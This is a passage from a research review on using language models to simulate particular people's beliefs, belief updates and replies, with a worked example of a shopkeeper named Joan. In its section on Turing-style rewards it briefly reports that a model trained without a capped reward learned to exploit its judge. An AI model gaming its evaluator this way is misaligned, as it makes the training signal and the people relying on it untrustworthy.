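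Li and colleagues also propose criteria, called RECAP, for judging such agents. An agent should be able to show the chain of beliefs that led to its opinion, represent the different ways people reason, and revise its beliefs sensibly when a condition changes. They would measure this by comparing the agent's belief graph with one drawn from a human interview, checking the agent's reasoning for consistency, and testing its response to hypothetical changes.

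GenMinds and RECAP are proposals, which the researchers call "conceptual scaffolds". The surveillance example is an illustration and doesn't compare the predicted drop in opposition with what the interviewee would actually have thought of more transparent cameras.

### Incoherence and rationalisation

One objection to belief graphs is that people are often incoherent, so an agent with orderly beliefs would be less realistic. Li and colleagues reply that they don't require perfect consistency. People's contradictory views usually have a history that explains them, and an agent should be able to reproduce how someone came to hold a contradiction and when they would resolve it. Joan, for example, might want less traffic outside her house but more outside her shop. A graph can represent both wishes and the reasons for each, whereas random contradictions in a model's output have no such reasons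 behind them.

The other objection is that people often decide first and make up their reasons afterwards, as language models are accused of doing. The reply is that even poor human justifications draw on a person's memories, values and ideas about causes, while a language model's do not. This answers only part of the objection. If Joan opposed the closure because she dislikes the councillor who suggested it, but later gave an interviewer her customers' cars as the reason, the graph would include the cars but not the councillor. It would then wrongly predict that reading the survey would change her mind. An interview can't rule out this error, but watching what she does after reading the survey might.

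### Predicting how 54 people would change their minds

Largely the same group later tested whether language models can predict a particular person's beliefs (*HugAgent*; Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025). They collected usable data from 54 people on healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning. A chatbot interviewed each person, building a belief graph during the interview and using it to choose questions. For example, if someone mentioned privacy without saying how it affected their support for cameras, the chatbot would ask. In a separate questionnaire, participants said how their views would change under new conditions, such as a rule that footage is kept for only two days.

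The models read the interview and predicted whether the person thought that a given factor, such as more reliable technology, would raise or lower support for the policy. They also predicted how the person had answered the questions about new conditions. A predicted answer counted as correct if it was within two points of the person's answer on a ten-point scale, or within one point on a five-point scale.

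| | Current beliefs | Beliefs under new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| People answering again two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| Best model in each column | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| Random guessing | 51.9% | 43.1% |

Models came fairly close to the human score on current beliefs, although that score comes from only 13 people. They did much worse at predicting changes in belief. GPT-5-mini and Qwen-max were right about as often as a program that always gave the most common answer, though their errors were smaller on average. Longer interviews tended to help with current beliefs but made almost no difference to predictions of change.

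The models used what the person had said. GPT-4o's accuracy on changes was 63% with the person's own interview, 40% with only demographic details and 39% with someone else's interview. But its accuracy was only 45% when it predicted someone's views on one topic from their interview on another. Li and colleagues conclude that the models match statements within a topic and don't pick up how the person reasons.

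Most of the errors came from failing to predict that a belief would change. On healthcare, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a change would occur only 49% of the time, but it got the direction right 89% of the time. People who answered the questions twice scored 80% and 97% on the same measures. The study identifies a weakness that GenMinds is meant to fix, but it doesn't test whether GenMinds fixes it, because none of the systems compared used a belief graph to make predictions.

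### Keeping the stance outside the language model

The Belief Engine of Yang and colleagues is a working system with a narrower aim. It tracks a simulated person's stance on one proposition, a number from −1 for full opposition to 1 for full support. Each incoming message goes through five steps:

1. A language model extracts the separate arguments in the message and marks each as for or against the proposition.
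2. A scorer gives each argument a strength between 0 and 1. In some experiments, the scorer is a small model trained on people's ratings of argument quality.
3. The program stores the arguments. If a new one closely resembles an earlier one on the same side, only the stronger of the two counts.
4. Ordinary code calculates the stance from the arguments that count.
5. The language model writes a reply. It receives the stance as an instruction, along with the strongest arguments from each side and the recent conversation.

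The fourth step uses two formulas:

L = Σ p ln(1 + s g)

S = 2 / (1 + e^(−L)) − 1

For each argument, p is 1 if it supports the proposition and −1 if it opposes it, and s is its strength. The weight g is called anchoring for arguments the person starts with and uptake for later ones. L is the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the proposition, and S is the stance.

The formulas are easier to understand in terms of the odds themselves. Each supporting argument multiplies the odds by 1 + sg, and each opposing argument divides them by 1 + sg. Suppose the proposition is that the high street should stay open to cars. Joan starts with two arguments for it, that her customers drive and that her suppliers need to park. Pete then gives her three arguments against it. All five arguments have a strength of 0.8, and anchoring is 1.

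| Arguments counted | Odds in favour | Joan's stance |
|---|---|---|
| Joan's two | 1.8² = 3.24 | 0.53 |
| Joan's two and Pete's three, uptake 0.2 | 3.24 / 1.16³ = 2.08 | 0.35 |
| Joan's two and Pete's three, uptake 1 | 3.24 / 1.8³ = 0.56 | −0.29 |

With low uptake, Joan still favours keeping the street open after hearing all three of Pete's arguments, but with high uptake she changes sides. Either way, a researcher can look up which arguments moved her and by how much. Pete also gains nothing by repeating himself. In a controlled test, the stance stayed the same when researchers entered the same claim three or five times.

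The rule makes some questionable assumptions about people. If uptake is at most 1, no single argument can do more than double or halve the odds. Joan could watch every customer arrive on foot for a month, and if the program counted this as one argument, her stance would drop only from 0.53 to 0.24. Lowering anchoring from 1 to 0.2 makes Joan easier to persuade, but it also reduces her starting stance to 0.15. The formula adds up arguments regardless of who made them, so Pete's motives make no difference.

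Yang and colleagues found that both settings worked as intended. In debates about compulsory voting, agents based on GPT-4o-mini began strongly in favour, at about 0.93. After 15 rounds of counterarguments, agents with an uptake of 0.2 ended at 0.81, while those with an uptake of 1 ended at −0.49. The agents' replies also reflected their assigned stances. Another language model scored 630 replies without seeing those stances, and its average scores correlated with them at 0.96.

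An agent's actions may match its recorded beliefs less closely than its words do. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had agents play Werewolf, a game in which some players secretly work against the rest, while an external program tracked who was probably a werewolf. The villagers' side won 39% of games when agents received these estimates and 20.5% when they didn't, yet the agents' actions matched the recorded beliefs only about 21% of the time. The researchers could not explain the improvement. The villagers' side benefited more when only the werewolves received the estimates than when only the villagers' side did.

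### Replaying human discussions

To test whether the Belief Engine resembles real people, and not only whether its settings work, Yang and colleagues used the dataset from *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025). It covers 2,788 people in the United States in 697 groups of four. Each group discussed one of 107 controversial topics, such as whether euthanasia can be justified. Participants privately rated their agreement on a six-point scale and gave a reason. They then talked to each of the other three in turn, writing a short public post before each chat, and privately rated their agreement again at the end. The dataset records everything each person read, so a simulation can receive exactly the same messages.

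The Belief Engine predicted each person's final rating from their first rating and the messages they had received. This gave 2,495 usable trajectories. The table compares its root mean squared errors, on the scale from −1 to 1, with those of two simple alternatives. One assumes that nobody changes their mind, and the other adds up the same arguments linearly, without log-odds.

| Group | People | No change | Straight line | Belief Engine |
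|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,495 | 0.489 | 0.488 | 0.466 |
| Moved with the arguments | 542 | 0.718 | 0.689 | 0.395 |
| Moved against the arguments | 400 | 0.737 | 0.765 | 0.662 |
| Did not move | 1,379 | 0.000 | 0.037 | 0.006 |

Across all participants, the Belief Engine reduced the error by about 5% compared with assuming no change. An error of 0.466 is still large, roughly the distance between "lean disagree" and "lean agree". The researchers got a much better result for people who moved with the arguments, but they had sorted people into groups by how their opinions had changed and fitted separate settings for each group. That result isn't a prediction, because a builder simulating Joan before she talks to Pete doesn't know which group she will be in.

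Some of the improvement may have little to do with arguments. In this replay, anchoring multiplies the log-odds of the person's first answer, so a value below 1 moves everyone towards the middle before they have read anything. For people who moved against the arguments, the best settings had almost no uptake but still beat the assumption of no change, so that gain must have come mostly from anchoring. The linear alternative has no such adjustment, which makes the comparison less informative about log-odds. An earlier comparison that used the same evidence for both rules showed no clear difference in root mean squared error, and the linear rule had a slightly lower average error.

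The main advantage of the Belief Engine is that it makes assumptions visible. Someone who uses it to simulate a town has to state a number for how open each resident is to argument, and readers can dispute that number.

### One setting for stubbornness

Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, also keep the stance outside the language model but use a simpler rule. The stance is a probability, b = α / (α + β), where α and β work like counts of evidence on each side. The agent starts with counts α₀ and β₀, and their sum, κ, is its stubbornness. When it hears a remark, a language model rates how strongly the remark supports the first side, from e = 0 to e = 1. The counts then become

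α ← α₀ + γ(α − α₀) + e

β ← β₀ + γ(β − β₀) + (1 − e)

The factor γ makes older remarks fade while the starting counts remain. The researchers set it to 0.7.

Suppose Joan is 75% in favour of keeping the street open. If κ is 4, she starts with counts of 3 and 1, and one wholly opposed remark from Pete lowers her to 3/5, or 60%. If κ is 16, she starts with 12 and 4, and the same remark lowers her only to 71%. Because old remarks fade, Pete's remarks can never add more than 1 / (1 − 0.7), or about 3.3, to the opposing count. If he kept going forever, Joan would end up at 41% with κ at 4, but at 62%, still in favour, with κ at 16.

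Without fading, the rule would be an exact Bayesian update, and Akbar and colleagues prove that every population would eventually agree. Adding fading let them produce lasting disagreement as well as agreement. They ran 20 agents on a fictional policy question, using four language models. When they mixed stubborn camps with flexible agents, the final opinions closely matched the predictions of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a classical theory in which people are repeatedly drawn back to their first opinions.

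They checked the layer only against such theories, whereas Yang and colleagues used human data. The layer also treats every remark as new, so Pete could make progress by repeating himself. But the experiments revealed a problem that may affect other simulations. When all the agents were highly flexible and started with an average opinion of 0.50, they should have settled near 0.50. They did so with GPT-5.4, but settled at 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and at 0.01 with Llama-4-Scout. Each model distorted opinions slightly when turning them into words and back, and with some models the errors were all in the same direction. A researcher who saw only the final result might have reported that the public turned against the policy.

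### Simulated people conform too much

Without such a layer, the language model alone determines how much a character's beliefs change. Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, repeated an earlier human experiment with 12 open-weight models. The 341 participants had rated how much they believed statements, some of them false, about immigration or about oil and fuel. They then saw other people's ratings and could revise their own. Each completed three rounds, giving 1,023 samples. The models received each participant's demographic details and personality scores, along with the same ratings from others.

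The models predicted people's initial beliefs poorly. The highest correlation between a model's first ratings and those of the people it simulated was 0.31. The models designed to reason before answering tended to disagree strongly with the statements, two-thirds of which were false. The researchers suggest that these models may have identified the false ones. If so, this is another case of the curse of knowledge, since the participants often didn't know those statements were false.

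The models also changed their ratings more than people did. Proma and colleagues measured social influence as the correlation between how far someone's first rating was from the average rating they saw and how far they then moved towards it. This correlation was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, and significantly higher for eight. Larger models were not consistently closer to people. The short personas probably increased conformity because they gave the models little on which to base a stable opinion. The prompt may also have contributed, since it told the models to consider their neighbours' opinions and explain their "update", which implied that they should change their ratings.

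Chuang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave agents more information. Each agent received a participant's demographic details, first opinion and reason for it, then took part in a whole discussion in a group of four. Over the discussion, the spread of private opinions within a group, measured by standard deviation, fell by 0.10 in human groups and by 0.34 in groups simulated with Llama-3.1-8B. People also moved towards their partners' views, but less strongly than the agents did. In one case, a participant who distrusted the mainstream news barely changed their mind, while the simulated version announced "a change of heart" and finished at the opposite end of the scale.

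Politeness alone doesn't seem to explain this. An agent that agreed only to be pleasant should change what it says in public and keep its private opinion, but the spread of the agents' private opinions fell about twice as much as the spread of their public posts, which fell by only 0.18. Chuang and colleagues reduced this convergence by further training the model on what participants had written. The private spread then fell by 0.06, slightly less than in human groups.

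An explicit rule doesn't guarantee realistic disagreement either. Yang and colleagues had pairs of agents debate from opposing positions 1.5 points apart. Agents using the Belief Engine ended 0.53 points apart on average, compared with 1.12 for agents prompted to reconsider their views. Given the human discussions, the smaller gap may well be less realistic, at least at the uptake of 0.2 that the researchers chose.

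Language models don't always conform more than people. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people judged the length of lines after everyone else in the group had given the same wrong answer, and they went along with the group 32% of the time. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that models conformed only 10.4% of the time when they could reliably solve the tasks, and that each model conformed most on the tasks it found hardest. This might explain the results on opinions, since a model playing Joan has no right answer to check and may treat what others say as its best evidence.

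People also conform to be accepted, which psychologists call normative conformity. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) found signs of this in language models. Models could conform more when they expected to be evaluated afterwards or to keep dealing with the same group, but the effects differed greatly between models. Joan will go on living next to Pete, so she might well express more agreement with him than she feels. To represent this, a builder needs to record her stance separately from what she says to him.

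In the HugAgent study, by contrast, models too often predicted no change. That study tested how people would react to a new condition, such as a limit on storing footage, and did not involve anyone else's opinion. Models may respond too little to changes in the facts and too much to other speakers, which would explain both results. If so, a simulated Joan might not change her belief in response to the survey itself, but then change it as soon as Pete mentioned the survey.

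Giving agents different personas may not be enough to keep a simulated town diverse. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies et al., 2026), 48 networked agents judged medical statements over ten rounds. Assigning roles such as physician or mathematician changed how individual agents revised their beliefs, but had little effect on how far the group agreed. Switching some agents from the shared model to versions trained on specialist subjects had a large effect on agreement. These agents weren't simulating particular people, and the specialist models may simply have known different facts. Still, the residents of a simulated town who all run on one model could agree because of that model rather than because of their own traits.

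### Whether people update like Bayesians

Both belief layers borrow from Bayes' rule, in which new evidence multiplies the odds of a proposition by a likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing the evidence if the proposition is true, divided by its probability if the proposition is false. The Belief Engine uses the quality of an argument instead of this ratio, and the two can differ widely. If Pete would praise the closure whether or not it was a good idea, his praise has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change Joan's belief, however well he puts it. Yang and colleagues call their rule "Bayesian-inspired" and don't claim that people form beliefs this way.

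Some evidence suggests that people reason in a Bayesian way. Li and colleagues cite research in which young children drew roughly Bayesian conclusions about causes. But studies of adults have found systematic departures, such as base-rate neglect, where people give too little weight to how probable something was before the new evidence arrived. Proma and colleagues review research in which people didn't update at all, moved only in small steps or discounted messages they disagreed with. Some studies have also found a backfire effect, where contrary information strengthens the original belief.

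Neither layer can represent backfire directly, because an argument against a proposition never raises support for it. In the replay of human discussions, 400 of the 2,495 people (16%) moved against the arguments they had received. Those arguments may have backfired, but the program may also have missed what persuaded these people, and people sometimes change their answers even when nobody has argued with them. When participants retook the HugAgent questions after two weeks, with no new arguments from the researchers, about 14% of their answers about new conditions fell outside the permitted margin.

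Behaviour that looks irrational can also fit Bayes' rule once a person's other beliefs are included. If Joan thinks the council invents its figures, it is reasonable for her to ignore the survey. If she thinks it publishes surveys only to cover up bad news, the survey might even make her more certain that her customers drive. A single stance can't show whether she is reasoning this way or being stubborn, but a belief graph that included her view of the council could.

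A builder could tell the two apart by having someone Joan trusts present the same finding. Her daughter could spend a week at the till counting customers who arrive on foot. If that convinces Joan, the builder should lower the weight she gives to anything the council says and leave her open to other people. The Belief Engine would need an extra setting for this, because it applies the same uptake to her daughter, Pete and the council.

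## Turning modelled mental states into words and choices

Suppose a designer has correctly described Joan, who believes most of her customers drive, wants to protect her takings and values her independence. The agent playing her still has to work out what she will say to Pete and how she will vote. It can get this wrong because language models often identify what someone believes and then predict an action that doesn't fit the belief. Modelling her mind is worth the extra work only if the agent then predicts what she says and does better than a model trained to imitate what people write or choose.

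### From what Mary knows to what Mary does

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested these steps separately with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Three questions follow:

1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
2. Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
3. Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable?

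The story doesn't mention what Mary sees or thinks, so a model has to use the fact that shoppers can't see inside a closed can. The correct answers are that she is unaware, will pay, and acts reasonably in paying. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five models, including GPT-5, which Gu and colleagues added in a later version. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
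|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

Several judgement scores are far below chance, which suggests that the models answered as if Mary knew about the mould. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and alert animal control. It gave the same answer when told to think step by step, because it reasoned about how dangerous the snake was rather than what the neighbour could see.

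When Gu and colleagues reminded a model of its own answer about awareness by including it in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67% to 97% on behaviour and from 25% to 84% on judgement. GPT-4o's judgement score rose only to 42%. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made little difference. A builder who wants Joan to act on her belief about her customers should therefore put that belief in the prompt each time she makes a decision, rather than rely on the model to infer it again.

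The test may exaggerate the gap. Every main character is unaware of the hidden fact, so the right answer about awareness is always "no", and the right judgement is always that the person acted reasonably. A model biased towards answering "no" would do well on awareness and badly on judgement without understanding either question. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored 92% on awareness but 22% on behaviour and 49% on judgement, which suggests such a bias more than an understanding of people.

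Newer results still show the gap, at least in small models. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B scored 99% on awareness, 29% on behaviour and 26% on judgement. Showing the model one answered question from the same group of stories raised behaviour to 66% but lowered judgement to 14%. Gu and colleagues had reported 88%, 39% and 55% for the same model, so the size of the gap probably depends on how researchers ask the questions and score the answers.

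*Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gave 891 of the SimpleToM questions to newer models. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 50% correctly and DeepSeek V4 Flash 67%. These totals combine the easy question with the hard ones, so they don't show which kind the models got wrong. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and the gap may be smaller in the strongest current models.

Models have a similar problem with real conversations. In *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026), models read part of a counselling, emotional-support or fundraising conversation and chose the best description of a speaker's mental state. Most were right at least 80% of the time. In a separate task, they received only a description of the speaker's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge and trust, and picked which of four options was the real continuation of the conversation. Most models scored near or below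 the 25% expected from guessing, but Gemini 3 Pro scored about 83%.

The second task is unusually hard because the model can't see what the speakers have been talking about. Yadav and colleagues discarded almost half of the items because human checkers didn't agree on them. They then had experts try 20 of the rest, and a domain expert got all 20 right. Weaker models scored up to 76 points higher when the researchers gave them Gemini's written reasoning. So a list of Joan's mental states, even if correct, may be of little use to a model that can't reason from them to a reply.

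### How HumanLM learns to write as a person

Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HUMANLM*, try to train a model to do this. They think a model trained to imitate someone's comments may learn that the person likes emojis but miss that they are angry with the government. Their system, HumanLM, learns to describe six kinds of mental state and then writes a reply based on them.

| Dimension | What it covers | Joan, talking to Pete |
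|---|---|---|
| Belief | What the person thinks is true | Most of her customers drive |
| Goal | What they want | To stop Pete persuading the neighbours |
| Emotion | What they feel at the moment | Irritated, a little worried |
| Value | What they care about in general | Running her own business |
| Stance | Their position on this matter | Against the closure |
| Communication | How they put a reply together | Asks for figures before she disagrees |

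Wu and colleagues separate values from stances because the two can conflict. For instance, someone who values honesty may still tell a child that Santa Claus is real. They separate emotion from stance because two people who oppose the same policy can feel differently about it, with one outraged and the other only worried.

Training uses replies that real people wrote, and has four steps:

1. The model reads a profile of the user and the post they replied to. It then writes several alternative descriptions of the user's state on one randomly chosen dimension.
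2. Another language model, the judge, compares these descriptions with the real reply and scores each from 0 to 1 for consistency.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce descriptions like those that scored well.
4. The model also practises full replies. It reasons about the user's states, decides which to emphasise and writes a reply, which the judge compares with the real one.

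The judge evaluates the alternatives together because it scores them too generously one at a time. It might give full marks both to "direct, without explanation" and to a more accurate description that mentions the user's mocking sarcasm.

Scoring each mental state separately gives the model clearer feedback. Suppose one draft of Joan's reply gets her stance right but her emotion wrong, and another does the opposite. A judge that scores only whole replies may give both drafts the same score, and the model won't learn what was wrong with either. If the judge scores stance and emotion separately, each error lowers a different score.

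### What HumanLM's results show

Wu and colleagues tested HumanLM on Humanual, a collection of 216,000 responses from 26,000 users. It contains comments on news videos and political blogs, book reviews, replies to personal problems on Reddit, messages to chatbots, and emails from the energy company Enron. For all but the chatbot messages, another model wrote each user's profile from up to 20 of their earlier responses, and the test used later posts that were absent from the training data.

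A judge scored how well each simulated reply matched the main points of the real one. HumanLM beat the best alternative on every dataset, by 16.3% on average. The gain is relative, and the scores are low. On the Reddit posts, for example, the score rose from 23.8 to 25.6 out of 100. HumanLM averaged 13.2 over the six datasets and only 6.1 on messages to chatbots, so it usually misses most of what the person said.

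Models trained only to imitate replies did worst. They captured people's tone, but their replies were too long and often took the opposite side. The more informative comparison is with a model that also reasoned before replying and learned from the judge's scores, but was scored only on its replies. It averaged 10.4, so the separate training on mental states seems to have added almost three points.

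These numbers depend heavily on language-model judges. Wu and colleagues used one model to score the states and replies during training and a different one to score the replies in the test. A third model ranked the systems in the same order on the political comments, but all three could still share a bias toward certain replies. The judges also have only what people wrote to go on, so they can't tell whether a user felt the emotion that HumanLM attributes to them. If Joan hides her irritation from Pete, the training will reward a description of her as calm.

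A study with 111 people provides a check on the judges. Participants answered questions about themselves, wrote a reply to a Reddit post, and then rated how similar three simulated versions were to their own reply. HumanLM's version was the most similar for 41.4% of participants, compared with 30.6% for the untrained model and 27.9% for the model trained only on reply scores. Its average similarity rating was 6.5 out of 10, and its lead over both alternatives was statistically significant. The paper is inconsistent about how many participants found HumanLM's reply mostly similar or nearly identical to their own, giving 55.9% in the introduction and 68.6% in the results.

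The participants' ratings support the training on mental states. They also give a reason to be careful with the judges, because training on reply scores alone improved the model's ratings from the judge but not from the participants.

### Interviews and digital twins

A builder can ask people what they think instead of training a model to infer it. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues recorded two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions. To simulate a participant, they put that person's whole transcript into a language model's prompt. The agents had no separate records of beliefs or goals, although the interviews contained many of both.

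The agents then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. They matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. Agents given only demographic details scored about 71% on the same measure.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reported a less encouraging result in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement*. A digital twin is a simulation of a particular person built from extensive data about them, in this case their answers to hundreds of earlier questions. Across 164 outcomes in 19 new studies, the twins' answers had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the real people's answers.

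The two findings conflict less than they appear to. If 80% of people agree with a statement, an agent that always agrees will match 80% of them without knowing anything about them as individuals. This would not improve a correlation, which measures how well the agent can tell who will agree more than others. The digital twins were also tested on new experiments, while many of the survey's questions were about the kind of attitudes people discuss in a long interview. An interview with Joan would probably reveal what she thinks of the council, but perhaps not how she would react to a new loyalty scheme.

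### Learning from choices

Centaur was trained on more than ten million choices from psychology experiments, rather than on interviews or stated beliefs. Its training data doesn't link one participant's choices across different experiments. Centaur can therefore continue a person's run of choices in one task, but it has no examples of how people who gamble cautiously behave when they have to share money.

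Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, had 601 people each complete tasks from two of four groups. The tasks included gambling, choosing between sooner and later rewards, estimating quantities and dividing money. The researchers trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from the same person's choices in another. They compared it with a smaller version of Centaur that they trained from Qwen3-8B, not with the original 70-billion-parameter model.

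To test whether the model used information about the individual, the study compared three kinds of input. In tasks about risk and delay, the model's error was 0.79 when the input included the same person's earlier choices, 0.86 when it included someone else's, and 0.89 when it included nobody's. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what people did. Including the person's own earlier choices, rather than nobody's, raised that probability from about 41% to 45% on average.

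Cross-Centaur may represent something like a person's mental state without describing it in words. Asano and colleagues gave the model people's choices from a gambling task in which the payoffs kept changing, followed by the rules of a card game, but none of their choices in it. They could partly read from the model's internal activity how willing each person was to take risks in the card game, although nobody had told the model to look for this. Because this trait isn't written out, a designer can't make the simulated person bolder by editing a written description.

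The gains shrank when the model predicted choices in a kind of task missing from its extra training, and on some tasks it did slightly worse than its version of Centaur. All the data comes from controlled experiments with explicit options. Someone simulating Joan has no such record of her choices, and the experiments don't test whether a person's behaviour in a card game helps predict their vote.

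### Rewarding replies that could pass as the user's

HumanLM and plain imitation both compare a simulated reply with the one the person happened to write. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reject the assumption that this one reply is the right standard, since the same person could have written many others. Joan might answer Pete with a joke on Monday and a complaint on Tuesday, so a simulator shouldn't be penalised for producing a joke when she happened to complain.

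Their method borrows its measure of success from the Turing test, in which a machine passes if people can't tell it from a human. A judge sees the user's history and two replies, one real and one simulated, and rates from 1 to 7 which is more likely to be the user's own. A rating of 7 means that the simulated reply looks more authentic. The reward is

r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6,

where s is the rating. Capping the rating at 5 removes any incentive to seem more human than the human. In early trials without the cap, the model had learned to exploit the judge in this way.

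Wang and colleagues also asked 360 people to pick the real reply. On chatbot conversations, participants mistook the new method's reply for the real one 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a model rewarded for similarity to the real reply and 49% for one trained only to imitate. On Reddit discussions, the rates were 50% for the new method, 52% for similarity training and 41% for imitation. In the researchers' automatic evaluation, the new method matched the content of real replies about as well as similarity training did.

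The comparison used HumanLM's similarity reward but not its training on mental states, so it doesn't show which of the two complete systems is better. The two systems also have different aims. Someone who knows Joan's style might accept either a grumpy "yes" or a grumpy "no" as hers. Either reply is good enough for testing a chatbot, but a council that wants to know how she will vote needs the answer she would actually give.

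### Explicit states in patients and assistants

HumanLM describes each state separately, while *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) also models the connections between states. It was built mainly to simulate therapy patients, and it represents a patient as a network of situations, thoughts, emotions, behaviours and bodily sensations. Unlike the belief graphs in GenMinds, this network can contain loops. For example, an anxious patient may avoid talking about a problem, become more isolated and grow more anxious as a result.

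SimAI has two models. The Observer reads a patient's profile and draws the network, using what it learned from 516 published psychotherapy cases. The Actor plays the patient, with some connections marked as ones the patient doesn't yet recognise or report. After a practice conversation, the Observer draws the network again from the transcript alone. The closer the new drawing is to the original, the more the training favours that conversation. This makes training possible without a correct reply to compare with, but it rewards consistency with the network, which may be wrong about the patient.

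Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees each wrote a patient profile and interviewed four simulators that used it. They gave SimAI the highest average rating for authenticity, 4.60 out of 5, and for resemblance to the intended patient. SimAI scored 3.87 for staying in role, well below the best alternative's 4.47. Li and colleagues suggest that raters may have seen SimAI's more varied behaviour as inconsistent. They acknowledge that a realistic performance doesn't show that the network matches what drives real patients. Nobody compared the simulated patients with the people in the case reports.

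*Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated minds to train assistants. Its program invents a user and updates a record of the user's goals, mood and concerns during the conversation. One model uses this record to write the user's messages, and another, called the Oracle, uses it to write well-informed answers. The researchers then train an ordinary assistant on those answers without showing it the record, so that it learns to respond to needs the user hasn't stated.

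Three open models trained this way followed users' preferences better, gaining 27 to 41 percentage points on one test. Qwen and Llama also improved on questions about what characters believe and do, but OLMo's scores fell by 7 to 8 points on two of the three theory-of-mind measures. The Oracle has complete access to the simulated user's mental state because the program generated it. This helps in training assistants, but it isn't evidence that real users have such minds or would behave as the simulated ones do.

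### Why personas flatten groups

If a persona prompt describes a 61-year-old woman who owns a bakery, the model will tend to fill in details the prompt leaves out with whatever its training text most often associates with such women. This leads to what researchers call flattening, where a hundred runs of the prompt produce similar bakers, even though a hundred real ones would disagree about many things.

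In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson (2025) compared four language models with 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups. The models' answers varied less than those of real group members. For some groups, the answers also resembled what outsiders say about the group more than what its members say about themselves. The researchers trace both problems to training. Models learn to produce likely text, which favours typical answers over unusual ones, and most training text doesn't reveal whether its author belongs to the group it describes.

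Adding mental states doesn't solve this if the model infers them from the same few facts. It may infer that a woman of Joan's age dislikes change, values tradition and feels anxious about the future, and then have her oppose the closure for those reasons. Her answer is still a stereotype, but the explanation makes it more convincing. The real Joan opposes the closure because of a mistaken belief about her customers, which the model couldn't infer from her age.

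Making the simulated people more varied isn't enough either. SimAI produced more diverse patients from one short profile than three other simulators did, but the study didn't test whether their diversity resembled that of real patients. Randomly assigned opinions would look diverse too. Information about the individual helps more. In the HugAgent study of 54 people, GPT-4o predicted changes of opinion much better from a person's own interview than from demographic details. Even with individual information, simulated people can vary too little, as Peng and colleagues' digital twins did compared with the people they represented.

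### Comparing the routes

No study has compared all these methods on the same people, and the measures in the table differ too much to rank the methods. The table shows what a builder would need for each method and what evidence there is that it works.

| Method | Data about the person | Accuracy for individuals | Ability to answer what-if questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | A few facts | Low, with answers close to the group stereotype | Answers any question, but from the stereotype |
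| Long interview | About two hours of conversation | 85% of people's own consistency on a survey | Depends on whether the person explained their reasons |
| Cross-Centaur | Choices in another task | Small but consistent gain from knowing the person | Weaker on unfamiliar kinds of task |
| Turing reward | Earlier messages | People mistake its replies for the user's about half the time | Untested |
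| HumanLM | Up to 20 earlier responses | 13.2 out of 100 on its benchmark, best of three in the human study | States are readable, but nobody has tested changing them |
| SimAI | A short profile | No comparison with real individuals | Network is editable, but its predictions are untested |

Explicit mental states should help most with what-if questions, since a model can match people's current choices for the wrong reasons. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, give an example from shopping. According to a theory in economics, people who see a purchase as a treat pay more attention to quality and less to price, so they more often choose an expensive jam over a cheaper one. All 12 language models in the study also chose expensive products more often when the prompt presented the purchase as a treat.

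For the ten models where this was possible, the researchers then varied prices and quality to see what explained these choices. The model became both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality in only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt. A shopkeeper using such a model might get the right answer about whether gift wrapping sells expensive jam, but the wrong answer about how much the price could rise. Sun and colleagues compared the models with the theory and earlier human findings, not with people making the same choices, and they tested general-purpose models with no special training on human behaviour.

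An agent with explicit states offers a more direct way to ask what-if questions. As with a belief graph, the designer could edit Joan's belief about her customers and see whether her reply to Pete changes. It may not change, because a model can state a belief and then reply in a way that doesn't reflect it, as the SimpleToM results show. It may also change too much if the model bases her opposition to the closure on the new belief alone. Wu and colleagues compared HumanLM's replies with people's replies to unaltered posts. To test it on what-if questions, they would have to give the same people a new fact, ask them to reply again, and check whether editing the simulated belief changes HumanLM's reply in the same way.

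## Question-and-answer tests of theory of mind

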